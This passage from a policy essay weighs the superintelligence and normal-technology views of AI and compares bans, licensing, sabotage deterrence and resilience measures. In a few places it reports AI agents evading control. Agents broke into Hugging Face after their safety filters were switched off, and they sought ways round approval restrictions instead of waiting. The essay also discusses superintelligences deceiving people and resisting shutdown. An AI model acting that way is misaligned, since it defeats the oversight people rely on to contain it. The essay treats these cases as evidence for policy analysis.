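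### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and planned their analysis in advance. Some people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then reported how worried they were about different risks.

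Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People also consistently put current threats ahead of existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about dangers in the distant future does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as an example of a wider tendency for people who worry about one danger from AI to worry about others too.

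The experiments measured what people said they felt soon after reading a few headlines, which is narrower than what critics are concerned about. They don't show the effects of years of coverage, or whether talk of extinction takes ministers' time and research money away from other problems with AI. A person can easily fear two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on runaway AI can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software.

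Anthropic's public survey provides a rough test of whether warnings change what people believe about AI, because Coxon's posts about extinction reached an enormous audience on 8 September 2026, between two rounds of the survey. The share of Americans expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in the second half of September, too large a change to be due to chance. But AI also solved a famous mathematical problem that month, which seems a likelier explanation for the rise than Coxon's posts. The growth implied by people's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

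Campaigners have a different complaint, that talking about extinction doesn't get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That advice fits the polls, but it is about persuasion, and people's difficulty in picturing a danger doesn't reduce it.

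For the effect on institutions, the best available analysis is philosophical. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument as a claim that extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
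- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, find little support for any of them. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They grant that some distraction is possible, because a measure that helps with one kind of risk may do nothing for another.

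They dismiss the first effect too quickly. They see no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment and credit the boom to ChatGPT, which is fair for the money that came after 2022. But Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the earliest people to warn about extinction, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. So the warnings seem to have helped create the companies that campaigners now want to stop.

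### Who gains from the framing

Some critics regard talk of superintelligence as more political than predictive. The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that such talk encourages countries to race and gives a small group of executives control of the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad says companies use it to look responsible while escaping pressure over the harm they do now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who fund AI and then warn about it.

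Critics also say the language makes software seem to have a will of its own. In a 2023 reply to calls for a pause in AI development, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues insisted that responsibility lies with the people who build AI systems, not with the systems. In the case of the break-in at Hugging Face, a headline about AI escaping from a laboratory is accurate, but it leaves out that OpenAI's staff had switched off the models' safety filters and then let the test continue after a warning. If the public blames the AI for the break-in, it will hold OpenAI less responsible.

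Fear of superintelligence could also strengthen the largest companies. A safety rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but it would put most start-ups out of business. Governments that believe one dangerous technology will decide the future may also prefer to deal with a few firms they can watch.

People who want AI developed faster can use the same idea. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In September 2026, Trump used the term "super intelligence" to argue for winning the race with China. A leader who believes superintelligence would be as powerful as campaigners say, but doubts that it would be uncontrollable, has a strong reason to want it first. Campaigners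 who stress its power without convincing people of the danger may therefore help to start the race they fear.

These criticisms are about the effects of a claim, and a claim can be true even if it is useful to somebody. In 1906 the biggest American meatpackers came to support taxpayer-funded federal inspection, which helped them sell meat abroad, but the slaughterhouses really were filthy. Motives matter more when the only evidence is somebody's word. The expectations of Anthropic's employees therefore deserve less weight, whereas an argument about off switches should be judged on its premises, whoever makes it.

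Commercial interest is a reason to discount sceptics' claims as well. Nick Clegg told people to concentrate on AI's present problems while he was head of global affairs at Meta, which was building advanced AI and had as much reason as its rivals to avoid new rules. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries such as tobacco and oil have usually played down the dangers of their products.

### Human failings and chances to stop

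Swoboda and colleagues examine two further objections that do not depend on anyone's motives. According to one of them, the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only when combined with carelessness, ignorance or malice. On this view, people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

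The events of summer 2026 fit this argument well, since most of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary carelessness. But Swoboda and colleagues point out a problem with its first step: if building an uncontrollable machine counts as a human failing, then so does every disaster caused by technology, and the advice to reduce human failings is too general to act on. Learning which failings matter most requires studying how a superintelligence might get out of control, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

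The other objection is that people would have many chances to stop. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would want to keep them alive, at least until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

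Swoboda and colleagues doubt the chances that would come once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, deceive people and find resources without human help. They derive these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence, so their reply will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that intelligence brings that kind of power. Schmidt's question now has a partial answer. People at OpenAI did turn off the model behind the July attack, but only weeks after colleagues had seen the first warning signs.

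The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Stopping is most dependable at this stage, because no machine exists yet that could interfere. But the advice works only if everyone able to build one follows it.

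## Choosing between prohibition, licensing and resilience

Most policies drawn from the superintelligence view would bind every developer at once, while the normal-technology view leads to policies that make society less vulnerable to harm, whatever developers do.

### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and clear public support. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

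A prohibition on superintelligence that lasts until experts reach a consensus could become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to agree about AI's risks, because the two camps hold worldviews that evidence probably won't reconcile.

In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But waiting for safety seems to have no downsides when none are mentioned, and the poll doesn't show how many people would still want to wait if it meant slower medical progress or letting China build it first.

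Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti had made the case at more length in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Even if a scientist learned to control superintelligence, Miotti argued, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without the solution, so safety research can't replace a rule that binds everybody.

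Miotti thinks governments could enforce such a rule because few companies supply the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the designs come from NVIDIA. Countries in the agreement would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside who tried to build it. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

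MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training any new model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some existing models needed more than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Each H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit.

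That margin would not last, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could achieve in under two months what would take them four years of training today. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research into better algorithms too, though it admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to check compliance, and thinks this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate dates from November 2025, and AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would have to watch them as well.

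Legislators have begun to draft national bans, but it is hard to define what a ban should forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably includes some of today's models. Breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, but the government does not (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

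Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that no test separates superintelligent systems from ordinary ones, so a real ban would have to stop all related research. MIRI's proposal would avoid this problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure, unlike intelligence. But this rule is crude, because it would ban some harmless large models and could miss a dangerous small one.

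Kaplan also objects that a data centre seen from space may be streaming films or processing shopping orders, and compares Miotti's plan to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. MIRI's inspectors would have continuing access to the chips themselves, at least until tamper-proof monitoring exists. This answers Kaplan's objection but makes the treaty much more intrusive than satellite surveillance alone.

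### Licensing and inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, demand audits and restrict the systems' use. They doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence, since that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

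The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported a similar agency that year, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used the idea to argue for a moratorium. Both programmes therefore include the same inspectors, who would decide which developers may proceed under licensing and check that nobody proceeds under a ban.

Three years later, in September 2026, the companies asked for less. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for much stricter rules in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Companies would need licences before development and before release, and would have to guarantee that their systems were safe and controllable. Executives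 whose systems caused significant harm would face criminal charges.

If licences required proof that a superintelligence was controllable, and no company could provide it, the agency would have to refuse every application and licensing would amount to a ban. The two policies differ when the evidence is mixed. Drug regulators can approve a medicine despite some doubt because they can withdraw it later. An AI agency would face similar doubt without being sure it could reverse a mistake. A fixed limit would also give officials less room to yield to pressure from applicants, which would be among the richest companies in the world.

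A deliberate slowdown is an option between licensing everything and banning superintelligence. The *AI 2027* team and their colleagues want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone gains if all slow down but a company that slows down alone falls behind.

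### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which would need no agreement between states. A country close to building superintelligence might soon dominate the rest, so its rivals would have a strong reason to wreck the project first. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think relations between the major powers already work roughly this way. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

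Sabotaging another country's AI project requires less trust than a treaty but a lot of information. A better algorithm leaves no trace outside the building, unlike a nuclear missile launch, which everyone can see. In July 2026 OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over an ordinary model. Sabotage also only delays a developer that has kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

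Deterrence is also aimed at a state that wants to dominate others. It protects much less against a company that builds an uncontrollable AI by mistake, since rivals may see no reason to attack until it is too late.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience measures into four groups.

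| Group | Examples | If a superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Warnings and defences | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Still helps |
| Spreading AI widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | May make it harder to control |

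They recommend the last group too, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. They prefer defences close to where the harm would occur. Restricting access to dangerous pathogens and laboratory equipment, for example, works against terrorists whether or not they use AI. They also oppose policies that limit powerful AI to a few developers, because only those developers' staff would have the access that safety research needs, and everyone else would be unprepared if a model leaked.

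MIRI answers that resilience only helps if people survive the failure. Some weapons may always be cheaper to use than to defend against, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may strike before it is ready. For example, software makers might eventually secure every important system, but there could be a dangerous period before they finish. Still, resilience is a poor substitute for prevention only against harms that would leave nobody to recover. A society with good hospitals and well-protected power stations would survive more kinds of accident, including many caused by AI.

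*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) offers another reason not to ban capable AI. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that even a very intelligent system has to test its ideas, and that tests take time. In his model, an agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β) × 0.1. An agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19%, so the cleverer agent is only 4.8 times as fast. In simulations of digital work, the cleverer agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when some steps needed slow approval from an institution.

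The simulations support using approval points, but they assume that the agent waits for approval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face instead looked for a way round their restrictions. The model also treats intelligence as skill in choosing among ideas already on the list, which limits how much difference intelligence can make. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker for purely digital work, where tests are fast.

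### What a ban would have to achieve

A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let q be the chance that the superintelligence view is right, L the loss from the catastrophe it predicts, r the share of that loss a ban would avert, and C the cost of a ban if AI is a normal technology. The expected gain from a ban is q × r × L, and the expected cost is (1 − q) × C. The ban therefore pays when

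q > C / (C + rL).

With C set at 1, the thresholds are:

| | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban averts half the loss (r = 0.5) | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| A ban averts a twentieth (r = 0.05) | 67% | 17% | 2% |

Two people with the same q can therefore disagree about whether a ban is justified. If we take q to be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would justify a ban in three of the six cases. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify it in one.

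Counting everyone who might live in the future makes L enormous, and the threshold then becomes tiny as long as r is above zero. If r is zero or negative, a ban is never worthwhile, however large q and L are. With L this large, the argument depends on whether a ban would reduce the danger at all.

A rough estimate of r is the chance that a ban holds multiplied by the chance that people use the time to make superintelligence safe. If those chances were 60% and 50%, r would be 0.3. MIRI thinks an American pause without China would gain only about six months, so r would be close to zero for a ban in one country. It thinks an agreement between the United States and China that they did not enforce elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

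The formula also leaves out the benefits a ban would delay if the superintelligence view were right. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases, and people who died during the wait would miss the cures. If B is that loss, the condition becomes q > C / (C + rL − B), provided that rL is larger than B. With r = 0.5, L = 100 and B = 20, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.2%. With r = 0.05, the ban would avert a loss of only 5 and forgo benefits of 20, so it could not do more good than harm.

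Kaplan's main example of forgone benefits is self-driving cars, which he thinks could prevent most of the million or more road deaths a year. MIRI's treaty exempts such specialised systems, so this ban would forgo few of their benefits. The treaty's limits on research and training would still hold back general models, which now help scientists in many fields.

A ban also has to be compared with other policies, not only with doing nothing. Suppose the loss L is 100, licensing costs 0.2 and averts 30% of the loss, and a ban costs 1 and averts 50%. Licensing then beats doing nothing if q is above about 0.7%, but a ban beats licensing only if q is above 3.8%. Someone who expects licensing to work fairly well therefore needs a higher estimate of q to prefer a ban.

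Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole method. There are no past cases from which to estimate q, as with insurance against AI catastrophe, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that do little harm if their assumptions are wrong.

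They are right that nobody can calculate q. But leaving developers free is also a bet, and people who die because others were allowed to take a risk lose their freedom too. The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to support a policy than for settling which policy is best.

### Whether a ban would concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that r is low or negative because restricting AI creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, a worm that exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows could spread across much of the world because so many computers ran Windows. If most of the economy relied on two or three permitted AI models, one flaw could likewise affect nearly everyone. A ban could make things worse if a secret project broke it, because everyone else would have only weak AI to defend themselves with.

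The Windows comparison is a better objection to licensing than to a universal ban. Licences would let a few companies build models that others could not, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop everyone from building more powerful models but let many companies keep offering existing ones. A secret project would still be a danger under a ban, and MIRI concedes that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating that danger and ending the treaty.

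The treaty would also concentrate power among its enforcers. It would begin with a council of two members, the United States and China, and would let governments track chips and researchers. MIRI argues that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company. That comparison favours a ban if somebody is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If AI is a normal technology, nobody will gain that much power, so the treaty would bring the harms of surveillance without preventing a worse concentration of power.

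Ending a ban might concentrate power even more than imposing it. One of MIRI's possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a single, globally monitored development project. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the policy writer Dean Ball warns that a group of governments with armies and police would then control the most powerful technology ever made. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Supporters of a ban have not yet convincingly explained who could safely be trusted to end it.

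### Washington's position

A worldwide ban would need the United States, and its president opposes one. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". Either version rules out a treaty like MIRI's, but "robust" would seem to rule out strict domestic rules as well.

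Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but calling for cooperation is much easier than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Congress had passed no mandatory national framework by September. A voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders and Casar's bill, which would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, is unlikely to pass.

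Yet in June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Mythos later returned in limited form with more safeguards. Days before Trump's speech in November, the government also moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The United States therefore has some of the tools that a ban or a licensing system would need, but it uses them case by case, mainly to protect national security and stay ahead of China.

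### Measures worth having on either view

Some measures would be useful even if AI were a normal technology, so their C is zero or less and they are worth adopting at any q. A duty to report incidents is the clearest example. Narayanan and Kapoor include it among their "no regret" policies, campaigners for a ban want it, and the companies asked the Security Council for better disclosure. It would be most useful if it covered accidents during testing, which current laws largely omit.

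Outside audits are nearly as easy to defend. Auditors would need a legal right to see training records and internal incident reports, so that a company could not decide what they saw, and a duty to keep trade secrets confidential. Whistleblower protection, technical experts in government and a reliable way to shut systems down also suit both views. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for both a reliable way to shut systems down and a ban on superintelligence.

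These measures would prevent only a small part of the loss if the superintelligence view is right, but they would help people find out whether it is. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the two programmes could take the same first steps.

Governments could also agree in advance on what would prompt them to take stronger measures. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, describes the legal scholar Jon Truby's proposal for a UN-backed emergency plan with agreed warning signs, triggers for action and shutdown procedures. Such a plan might come too late for a superintelligence that could already resist, but it would be useful for less capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to be ready to change course, and written triggers would make that readiness easier to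 check.

The two sides cannot share a policy on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them because this spreads power and gives defenders better tools. For people who fear superintelligence, each release of a more capable model removes a chance to stop. A mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken ban. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, though it will have lost years of benefits and may find the new agencies reluctant to close, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. This is a good reason to test the most capable models for longer before releasing them openly, but a much weaker reason to withhold models whose abilities are already widely available.
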